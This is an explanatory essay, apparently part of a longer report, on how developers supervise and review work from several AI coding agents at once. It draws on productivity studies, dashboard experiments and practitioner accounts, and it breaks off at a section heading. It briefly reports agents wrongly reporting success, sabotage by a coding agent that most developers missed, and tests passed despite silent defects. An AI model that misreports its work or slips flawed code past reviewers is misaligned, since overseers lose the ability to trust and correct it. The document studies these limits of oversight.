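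Even then, the person may give the wrong answer. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions, so participants saw 10 prompts, 7 of which they should have refused. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for people asked to approve every action, but blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions. With so few prompts, fatigue probably wasn't the main problem in either group. To answer well, a supervisor also needs to know what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it and what the original task allowed, and a bare command seldom includes that information.

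## Review at a firm that doubled its code output

A careful user might need 20 seconds to judge a permission prompt. Judging finished work usually takes much longer, and faster agents produce more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company as this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

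The unnamed company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. It did not limit their spending on AI coding tools, so its results are probably close to a best case. It supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used AI tools each month. Early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He et al. instead compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This method is called difference-in-differences. If the new target alone led everyone to open 10% more pull requests, the subtraction removes that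 10%.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, with the rest of the doubling due to company-wide trends whose causes the method cannot identify. Two alternative methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time, but its size remains uncertain.

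The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more and larger changes to judge, regardless of how much of the increase AI caused.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

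The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew so much, the change is easier to see in numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, which divide up roughly like this:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
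| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have done about as much detailed reviewing as before, and the company handled the extra changes in other ways. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

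A reviewer may approve a change silently after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong, and half of all pull requests received silent approval even before AI became common. But someone who approves twice as many changes, each of them larger, is probably reading them less closely.

Waiting times grew too. A pull request written by AI took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. It also drew about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. In an earlier study by the vendor Faros AI, cited in LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025), review time also rose, by 91% in teams that used AI.

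Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, counting from the first saved change. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes skipped detailed review. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and still took about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before code output surged.

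### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the study than at the start, and their share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. This is good evidence that the company did not merge many changes so bad that it had to undo them right away, but much weaker evidence that quality held up.

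Part of the problem is that reverts come later than the changes they undo, so fast growth can hide a steady or even rising failure rate. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in one month and reverts two of them two months later. If the team merges 200 changes in that later month, the two reverts equal 1% of that month's merges, although the team reverted 2% of the original changes.

Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a fault and choosing to undo the whole change. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never cause a revert. A developer with an agent may also find it easier to repair a faulty change than to undo it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They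 had no records of the bugs themselves, so they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

They checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Bug fixes were more common after such changes, but so were new features, which suggests these developers were simply busier. The check covered at most 14 days and counted only fixes by the same developer in the same repository, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired a month later.

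The change in reviewing makes the revert rate even harder to interpret. When fewer people read the code closely, reviewers catch fewer faults before merging, and fewer people know the code well enough to recognise a fault afterwards. A steady revert rate could therefore result from good code or from less scrutiny. A better test would be to take random samples of changes from before and after the surge, have experienced engineers review them without knowing which period each change came from, and track the faults in both samples for a year.

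### From code to released software

More merged code is useful only if it becomes software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether it does, using data on more than 100,000 developers who worked on public projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to unattended agents made up to 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program).

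The estimates for agents that work alongside a developer show where the gains shrink.

| Measure | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

The gain falls by 89 percentage points between commits and releases, and 44 of those points are lost before the developer opens a pull request. Review by colleagues cannot explain this early loss, because it starts only once a pull request is open. Some of the loss may still come from another kind of review, since developers often check an agent's work before showing it to anyone. The rest could come from deciding what is worth building, making the pieces fit together, or throwing away failed attempts. The comparison is rough because each row of the table covers a different group of developers, and the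 row for releases includes only those who had already published releases.

Counting releases may also understate progress, because a project that publishes a new version every month will probably keep to that schedule even if each version contains twice as many improvements.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the results for autocomplete fit best if the two are poor substitutes for each other. The model implies a ceiling. If the previous stage produced unlimited output while human effort stayed the same, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of at most

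(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in output from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. With the fitted values of θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. But "human effort" in this model includes review, coordination and design decisions, so the fit cannot identify which of them is scarce.

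The company that He and colleagues studied is a useful comparison because its extra code got through review. The share of pull requests merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Review limits output only while a company insists on it, and this company relaxed its reviews. The data end at the merge, so they don't show whether customers received twice as many improvements.

Demand is a separate limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Code review cannot have held these apps back, because they were already on sale. They may be worse than earlier apps, or people may not have found them, but the data don't show which.

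Review is therefore probably one cause of the gap between code and releases, but neither study shows that it is the main one. Whether it is the main cause matters less to a person supervising several agents than to an economist, because reviewing, deciding what each agent should do and combining the results all take that person's attention and count as interaction time.

### Why checking can cost nearly as much as doing

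A developer who writes a change by hand learns things like what the customer wanted, which other parts of the program depend on the code and why the obvious solution fails. A reviewer has to rebuild that knowledge before judging an agent's change. Suppose an agent makes the name field on an order form optional. The change may be five lines long and take seconds to read, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the invoicing system can handle an order without a name. The agent's summary may help but can be wrong.

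Agents also write faster than people read, so a person who tried to follow even one agent line by line would soon fall behind. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Including explanations and logs, agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while adults read about 5.3.

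But the main difficulty in reviewing finished work is probably understanding the changes and deciding whether they are right, rather than reading them fast enough. The average developer at He and colleagues' company changed about 12,500 lines in April 2026. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, a colleague could read all of them in five to ten hours, which leaves most of the month free.

Automated tests remove only some of that work. In August 2025, METR reported that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement its main function correctly.

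METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring one of the 15 up to an acceptable standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had needed about 78 minutes to do a whole task themselves, so repairs alone would have taken more than half as long as doing the work by hand, or a third as long for those that passed the tests. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, made by people who had not written the original code.

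The model in that study is now well out of date, but a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), found a similar gap. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to damage elsewhere in the program. METR had already adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

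That result is becoming dated too, since the newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the underlying benchmark "Flawed". At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests were merged about as often as others, although reviewers there were also becoming less thorough. Current agents presumably need fewer repairs, but a test still covers only what its author thought to check. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular change may also be too strict for other solutions.

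Answering a robotaxi's request takes much less work than reviewing code. Waymo's assistants can answer within seconds because the question is narrow and most of what they need is in the picture, although the mistake in Austin shows that they can still get it wrong. A code reviewer has to decide whether a change is acceptable, which is a much broader question, and much of the relevant information is in other files or known only to a customer. Other developers may also build on a bad change for years, whereas the robotaxi's situation is over in a minute.

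### Work that is easier to check than to do

Plenty of work doesn't have this problem. Finding the cause of a crash can take days, but if the crash happens reliably, a developer can confirm in a minute that it has stopped. The same is true of speeding up a program, if its results stay the same and somebody can time it. A computer can check some work completely, as with formal proofs, or very thoroughly, as when an agent rewrites a program that already has extensive tests.

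Other results are easy to judge by eye. A person can see whether a chart has the right labels or a button is in the right place without reading the code. If an agent searches a large program for every place that handles refunds, a person can quickly open the places it lists, but confirming that it missed none takes longer. A prototype or a script that somebody will run once and delete also needs little review as long as it cannot touch anything important, because mistakes in it do little harm.

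Review still takes a lot of effort when a fault would be rare, delayed or invisible in normal use, as with access controls, changes to how a program stores its data, and code that fails only when two events happen at the same moment. The same is true when nobody has written down what the result should be. Checking a feature's security may take much more effort than checking its appearance.

The difference greatly affects fan-out. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 20 minutes to review, the formula gives (30 + 20) / 20, or 2.5 agents. If a one-minute check is enough, it gives 31 agents. Both figures assume the supervisor does nothing else. Even so, no plausible improvement in the agent's speed or independence would make as much difference as a quicker check.

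A developer can sometimes make review less work by asking for evidence. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends that whoever submits a change include proof that it works, such as test results and a record of manual testing. Reviewers can then concentrate on the change's risks and purpose. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads. The company in their study set a target for the number of pull requests, but could not tell from that number that people were examining fewer of them.

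## ParallelPilot: an experiment in watching several coding agents

A developer can review an agent's work only after noticing that the agent has finished, which is easy to miss when several are running. Long and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, built a tool called ParallelPilot to help with this and tested it in August 2026. They drew on supervisory control theory, which engineers developed for aircraft and robots, so their experiment is a fairly direct test of whether fleet methods help people who run coding agents.

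### How developers kept track of their agents

The researchers first interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Half were PhD interns, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. On average, they estimated that 45% of their coding involved parallel agents, 49% a single agent and 6% no AI.

Eight of the 14 people typically had three sessions running. The most they had run at once was usually between three and eight, although one person also described using a cloud service to hand out small, isolated issues to 20 sessions. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's files or results. One found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

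They usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first. But waiting for an agent still takes some attention. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for agents, people who turned to something else said they kept an eye on both the agent and the other task, because the agent might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring their agents took real effort. Ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and some of them watched for a spinning icon to stop. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed things, most often questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. They periodically found an agent waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also forgot drones, which,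 unlike waiting agents, burn fuel in the meantime.

### What the tool does

ParallelPilot runs beside a developer's usual coding tools and has three parts, the first of which is a planner. The developer pastes in tickets (written task descriptions), and an AI model looks for tasks that depend on another task's result or would change the same file. In the researchers' example, two changes to a customer-support website involve the same file, so the planner schedules one after the other. Tests for a new feature also have to wait until the feature exists. The developer can edit the resulting timeline, which by default divides the work among three agents, each with its own copy of the code.

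The second part is a log of everything the agents do. A small AI model condenses the log into a one-line summary and, for a developer who has lost track, a history of each session.

The third part is a dashboard that sorts tasks into done, running and next. A task's card blinks yellow when its agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result before marking the task as done. The color depends on the agent's own report, so the card also turns green when the agent wrongly reports success.

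Commercial tools have similar displays. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) announced a single page for following agents and redirecting them while they work. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen in Claude Code that groups sessions by whether they need input, are working, are ready for review or have finished. A green icon means the task finished successfully and a red one means it ended with an error, so a false success would presumably be green here too.

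A dashboard doesn't remove the queue of requests either. *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that grouping them reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent request.

### What changed with ParallelPilot

Sixteen developers from one company took part in the experiment. Fifteen described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Each worked on a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. The researchers varied the order and which app was paired with ParallelPilot. Each app came with six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Without ParallelPilot, the developers used GitHub's Copilot agent and could still open several sessions, create worktrees and keep notes.

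| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 96 | 67 | 91 |
| People who completed all six tickets | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents* | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions* | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
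| Feeling in control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents* | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trust in the output* | 4.50 | 4.69 |

*Average of people's own ratings, from 1 to 7.

The last three differences are not statistically significant. The ticket totals follow from the published averages of 4.19 and 5.69 per person.

People completed 36% more tickets with the tool and finished sooner, so tickets per minute rose by 63%. The researchers published p-values for these results but no confidence intervals. Working back from the p-values gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 100% for the increase in speed, and of 0.4 to 1.5 for the extra agents. The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

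The extra agent is less impressive given that ParallelPilot's default plan uses three agents. The average peak with the tool was 3.25, so many people may simply have accepted the suggestion. Participants predicted that they could comfortably supervise 4.00 agents with the tool and 2.56 without it, but they had worked for only 20 minutes.

It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. People who reported more improvement in planning and coordination tended to have larger gains in completed tickets. Reported improvements in monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with the number of tickets completed. With only 16 people, these correlations are weak evidence that the planner contributed more to the extra output than the dashboard did.

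Some of the benefit may have come from advice rather than the software. Before using ParallelPilot, people watched a five-minute video that also taught the researchers' general advice on supervising agents. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would have made the measured benefit smaller.

The researchers did not measure code quality. They checked recordings and the resulting files to confirm that each completed ticket matched a change in the code, but participants did not have to review or merge anything. The 91 tickets are therefore changes that someone considered finished, and nobody knows how many a careful reviewer would have accepted. Leaving out review also removed much of what limits parallel work elsewhere, as at the company that doubled its code output.

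The tasks were short, and a log might help more in ordinary work, because someone who returns to an agent after a day has more to remember than someone who returns after five minutes. But developers with years of habits and their own scripts might gain less than these relative beginners did.

### Why people noticed more but did not feel more in control

ParallelPilot greatly improved people's sense of when an agent needed them, but not their sense that they could correct it. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it.

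The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real change. The same calculation as before gives a range for the change in perceived control from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 1.3. The ratings also measure how people felt, and a developer can feel in control of an agent without noticing that it is building the wrong thing.

Still, the result makes sense given what the dashboard shows. It can detect from an agent's log that the agent has stopped or asked a question, but a status card contains little of what a person needs to judge the work. That person has to know what the customer wanted, read the changes and try the result. For a drone, the status is often most of what the pilot needs. A pilot who sees a low battery warning already knows roughly what is wrong and what to do, whereas a developer who sees that a coding agent has "finished" still has to review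 the work.

The theory behind the tool mostly treats these two jobs as one. In Sheridan's account of supervisory control, the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns, and assessing the machine's performance is part of monitoring. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw their own process. The developers treated review as a separate stage, in which they compared the finished work with what they had intended. Many also had a waiting stage, when they left an agent alone and did something else. In 30 online discussions, the researchers marked 366 passages about review, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. They had selected discussions rich in comments about supervision, so these counts show what developers talk about, not how they spend their time.

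The fan-out formula with waiting time shows that a dashboard that removes the wait can help a lot when each check is short, but very little when each check is long. In the earlier example, an agent works alone for 30 minutes. Suppose that 10 more minutes pass before anyone notices that it has finished. That wait cuts fan-out from 31 agents to 3.7 if the check takes one minute, but only from 2.5 to 2 if it is a 20-minute review.

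An overview may even make it harder to judge the agents' work. Some participants said that checking each session by hand had reminded them what the agent was doing, and that they checked less when the tool kept track for them. One said they became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Another preferred working without ParallelPilot, partly because they hadn't thought as hard when using it. But 14 of the 16 participants preferred the tool overall, and nobody tested whether those who felt less involved missed more errors.

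### How well people judge an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested the judgment that the ParallelPilot experiment left out. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each, to do one at a time. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two. In the other two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

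People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each person supervised only one agent, so divided attention did not cause the misses. Most had intermediate Python skills and were checking code they would not have to maintain, so professional developers might do better. People who rated their Python skills higher caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

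Careful checking took time. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measured supervision by clicks and messages would miss much of this work.

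Directing people's attention to a problem only partly helps. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

A display designed to help people judge work, not just track it, has not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked a web-search agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots, and the new one added the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence for each.

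People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one, too small a difference to mean much. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent counted as met, even if it wasn't.

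A tick is more useful if it comes from a check that the agent's mistake cannot affect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily recognised faulty code when a test failed and a comment explained the problem. But in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), some of the 17 developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Better tests would turn more silent defects into failures that a dashboard can show. Someone still has to read the work to find the rest. GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* suggests reviewing similar changes together so that the reviewer switches context less often.

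## What developers report from running many agents since 2025

Developers who have run many agents for months have had to merge the code, maintain it and take responsibility for it. Their accounts are personal and uncontrolled, but they describe problems that a short experiment would miss, such as losing track of a session for days or forgetting how their own program works. Participants in the ParallelPilot experiment, for example, ran agents for 20 minutes at a time and never had to merge the results.

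### The first accounts, in late 2025

In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he was initially sceptical of running several agents at once, because he already struggled to review everything one agent wrote and expected more agents to leave him further behind. By October he was running several, because he had found kinds of work that barely distracted him from his main task.

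Willison reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time, but he also gave agents tasks that took little effort to review. Some were research, such as finding out whether two software libraries worked together, and he could throw the code away afterwards. Others were small maintenance tasks, such as getting rid of a warning about an outdated function. He also gave agents larger changes if he had already chosen the approach and written detailed instructions. He then only had to confirm that the agent had followed them, which was much less work than reviewing code he hadn't asked for.

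In terms of the fan-out formula, Willison had chosen tasks with a short review time. His most extreme case that autumn, which he described in later notes (Willison, 2026), fits this pattern. He had six terminal windows running the same instructions on six plugins. The work was repetitive, and the agents could not interfere with each other because each plugin had its own repository.

Others were already running more agents. Willison quotes Peter Steinberger, who kept between three and eight going in a grid of terminals, most of them in the same folder. He had tried worktrees but found a shared folder faster. The investor Tunguz could barely manage four agents, because one task might take 30 seconds and the next 30 minutes, and he forgot which agent was doing what. The most productive engineers he knew ran 10 to 15. They wrote detailed tasks, waited for all the results and threw away half.

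Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely Orosz in *New trend* that he started parallel agents less often than before because "it's only so much my mind can review". At that point, Orosz had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers. He suspected that they adapted easily because they were used to reviewing several colleagues' work and being interrupted all day.

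### Backlogs and fatigue in early 2026

By February 2026, Ronacher was worried about whole projects as well as his own workload. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) cites the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. When changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows, and eventually many of the waiting changes are too out of date to merge. His remedy is to limit incoming changes, as the coding-agent project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from contributors who aren't yet trusted.

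The same month, Willison couldn't find the branch, folder or cloud session containing a feature he had built the day before. The feature had been in a temporary folder that disappeared when his computer crashed, and Claude Code rebuilt it from its session logs.

In *Your parallel Agent limit* (April 2026), Osmani put his own ceiling at three or four agents. He was particularly tired by the background worry that an agent he hadn't checked for twenty minutes might be going wrong. Willison, whom Osmani cites, says that running four agents leaves him worn out for the day by 11 a.m. Osmani now sets the length of each session before he starts. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each.

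If those reviews fall within the two hours, each agent takes a quarter of Osmani's time, so fan-out is 4. Three agents keep him busy for 75% of the session, slightly above the 70% at which operators' performance declined in the drone studies. His ceiling is therefore about what the formula predicts, although he seems to have found it by trial and error.

Osmani's *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) puts the same limit in terms that programmers know from parallel computing. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that can run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from n processors is

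speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

where s is the share of the work that has to happen one step at a time. For coding agents, Osmani argues, that share is human judgment. If judgment takes a quarter of the total time, four agents make the work 2.3 times as fast, eight make it 2.9 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than 4 times as fast.

That ceiling is the same as fan-out, because s is the share of the supervisor's time that one agent takes up. Below the ceiling, Amdahl's law slightly underestimates the speedup, because it assumes that all parallel work stops while the serial part runs. In practice, three agents can keep working while the developer reviews the fourth one's work.

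### How one developer went from two agents to a dozen

*How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a changing limit. Duthu works at Mergify, which sells a tool for merging pull requests. In March 2026 he publicly recommended running no more than two agents. Each one needed frequent clarifications, approvals and corrections, and stalled when he looked away. By June he was opening a Claude Code session for almost every task and sometimes had a dozen open at once.

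One reason was that the agents needed less help from him. With auto mode on and a clear goal, an agent could usually take a task from plan to pushed code on its own. Duthu thinks this alone would have raised his limit only to three or four agents.

The rest came from realising that he had been treating two problems as one. He had to know which agent needed his attention now, and to find a particular agent again days later, when a colleague's review came in. He once searched some forty terminal tabs for a session whose folder and branch he could not remember. Subagents made the search harder, because the session he wanted was buried under the ones it had started. Claude Code's agent view now shows him which sessions are waiting. He also gives each session a clear name and pins it to the list until its code is merged and running.

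Duthu no longer worries much about how many sessions are open. He cares more about how many need him within the same five minutes, which he reports is almost never more than two. That is plausible if the agents rarely need help. If each of ten sessions needed him at random about once an hour, three or more would need him in only about 5% of five-minute periods. If each needed him about once every ten minutes, that would rise to nearly 90%. These estimates assume that the sessions are independent, so they would not hold during a shared fault such as a broken test server.

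Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, notes that his status display helps him find an agent that is stuck on a question but can't show whether the agent should still be working on that question.

In three weeks, Duthu closed about thirty small issues that had never been urgent enough to do by hand, such as rejecting an invalid character in a settings file. Most needed little from him, a handful needed a second attempt, and he would have written a couple of the fixes differently.

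The new limit was Duthu's colleagues' time. A person still reviewed every pull request, so the output he produced with little effort made more work for others. He admits that some of the thirty chores may have been left undone for good reason. He thinks the team became faster overall but gives no measurements.

Mergify tried to reduce the load by splitting large changes into smaller ones and having other agents review the code before a person saw it. For simple changes, it was also moving toward checking only that the code did what the issue asked and trusting the author for the rest. Duthu calls this a bet and says he cannot prove that the agents' reviews catch what a careful person would.

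### Fewer agents, or an agent to manage them

Accounts from autumn 2026 conflict. In *Week 37*, Snijder (2026), who heads AI at the Dutch IT company Info Support, describes running six agents on small, separate tasks until he looked at his screen and could not remember what he was doing. Some agents were editing the same folder, and one wrote files into his main copy of the project. Twice, something changed a setting that stopped git from working, and with six agents running, he could not tell which was responsible. He got a fraction of the extra output he had expected and spent an afternoon cleaning up.

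Snijder now allows himself two agents, each in its own worktree, with a name and a colour. He made the limit a firm rule because he expected to talk himself out of a guideline whenever another task seemed worth starting. He says he finished more work afterwards but gives no counts.

Separate folders would have fixed part of his trouble without reducing the number of agents, but they would not have helped him remember six tasks. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) quotes a complaint from someone who ran up to ten agents on most days and ended those days with his brain "fried" from jumping between conversations.

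Groth, who runs the Mac software company Cindori alone, had the same problem and handed the coordination to other agents. Each product or area, such as customer support, has an orchestrator agent that starts other agents, follows up on their work and brings him the questions that need a decision. Another agent sits above the orchestrators and sends him one summary each morning. Groth first set this up in OpenAI's Codex in late August and moved it to Claude Code after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. One of his products then had 478 pull requests merged in two weeks and another had 662 merged in five days, and he says he is now the bottleneck.

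In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) also describes working through a head agent. He built a new application in 78 hours and worked 20 to 24 of those hours himself, the equivalent of two or three full working days. He wants better tools for managing a fleet of agents.

Patrick McKenzie used to run two or three agents in terminals, the most he could sensibly manage alongside his own coding. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes his switch to Grimm, a hedge fund's internal tool that can run from two to more than a hundred Claude agents. He sends a short message to a manager agent, and a new agent starts work seconds later. He thinks developers have to stop writing code altogether to understand this way of working. McKenzie consults for the fund and discloses that it has a large stake in Anthropic.

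A manager agent reduces the number of conversations a person has to follow. It also puts another AI model between the supervisor and the work, so a false report can pass through two agents before a person reads it. Beck argues in *Genie Lessons* that agent swarms often leave the engineer with more coordination to do, when people want to describe a result and learn whether it is feasible and what it would cost.

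For some developers, the bottleneck has moved from code review to testing. At Miller's software tooling company, changes wait for automated tests (*AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development*, 2026). One of its projects has 46 separate test runs, and GitHub limits how many can run at once. Corwin has agents building a video game around the clock on several computers (*From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, 2026). They land about eight pull requests a day, and he spends an hour each evening playing the game to find out for himself whether it is fun.

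David Cramer of the software company Sentry sees human attention as the limit. Wroblewski (2026) reports in *Crazy Agent Scale* that Sentry's shared agent puts its questions and finished pull requests into an inbox, and that the team is experimenting with running all its work from it.

### What the numbers count

These accounts use very different measures, so their figures cannot be ranked.

| Account | Figure | What it counts |
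|---|---|---|
| Tunguz, on very productive engineers | 10 to 15 | Tasks started together, half of them discarded |
| Duthu | up to about 12 | Open sessions, some of them only waiting for review |
| Kalzumeus Software | 2 to over 100 | Agents that the tool can run |
| Corwin | about 8 a day | Pull requests landed |
| Groth | 662 in five days | Pull requests merged for one product |

Only the last two rows count accepted work, and acceptance can mean very little. Groth's 662 pull requests in five days come to one every four and a half minutes if he worked ten hours a day, not counting his other products. He cannot have reviewed each one carefully himself. In his system, a separate agent that has not seen the earlier discussion does the reviewing. His commit counts are also a poor measure of progress, because he used to work for a day or more before each commit and his agents commit much more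 often.

Developers who write about their agents are not a random sample. Those with striking results have more reason to publish, while those who tried three agents and went back to one may never write about it. Several of the writers also sell something related to their advice. Even honest writers may misjudge their speed. In an early 2025 METR trial, summarised by heyvaldemar, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between felt and measured speed is a good reason to distrust impressions. Osmani also finds that running 20 agents feels productive whether or not anything gets finished.

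Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) draws on data from the testing company CircleCI, not on anyone's impressions. It covers more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. The number of runs active on unmerged branches on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams were not delivering software any faster. This fits developers' accounts of starting much more than they finish. However, the data do not show how many agents each person ran, and CircleCI has a commercial interest in this problem.

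The advice also goes out of date quickly. Duthu's limit of two agents lasted about two months. Groth got much better results after changing models, with what he describes as the same setup, although he had also had a month of practice by then. His change came about three weeks after Snijder published his limit of two, so a newer model might let Snijder run more agents too, though it would not necessarily help him remember what they were all doing.

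### Losing track of one's own code

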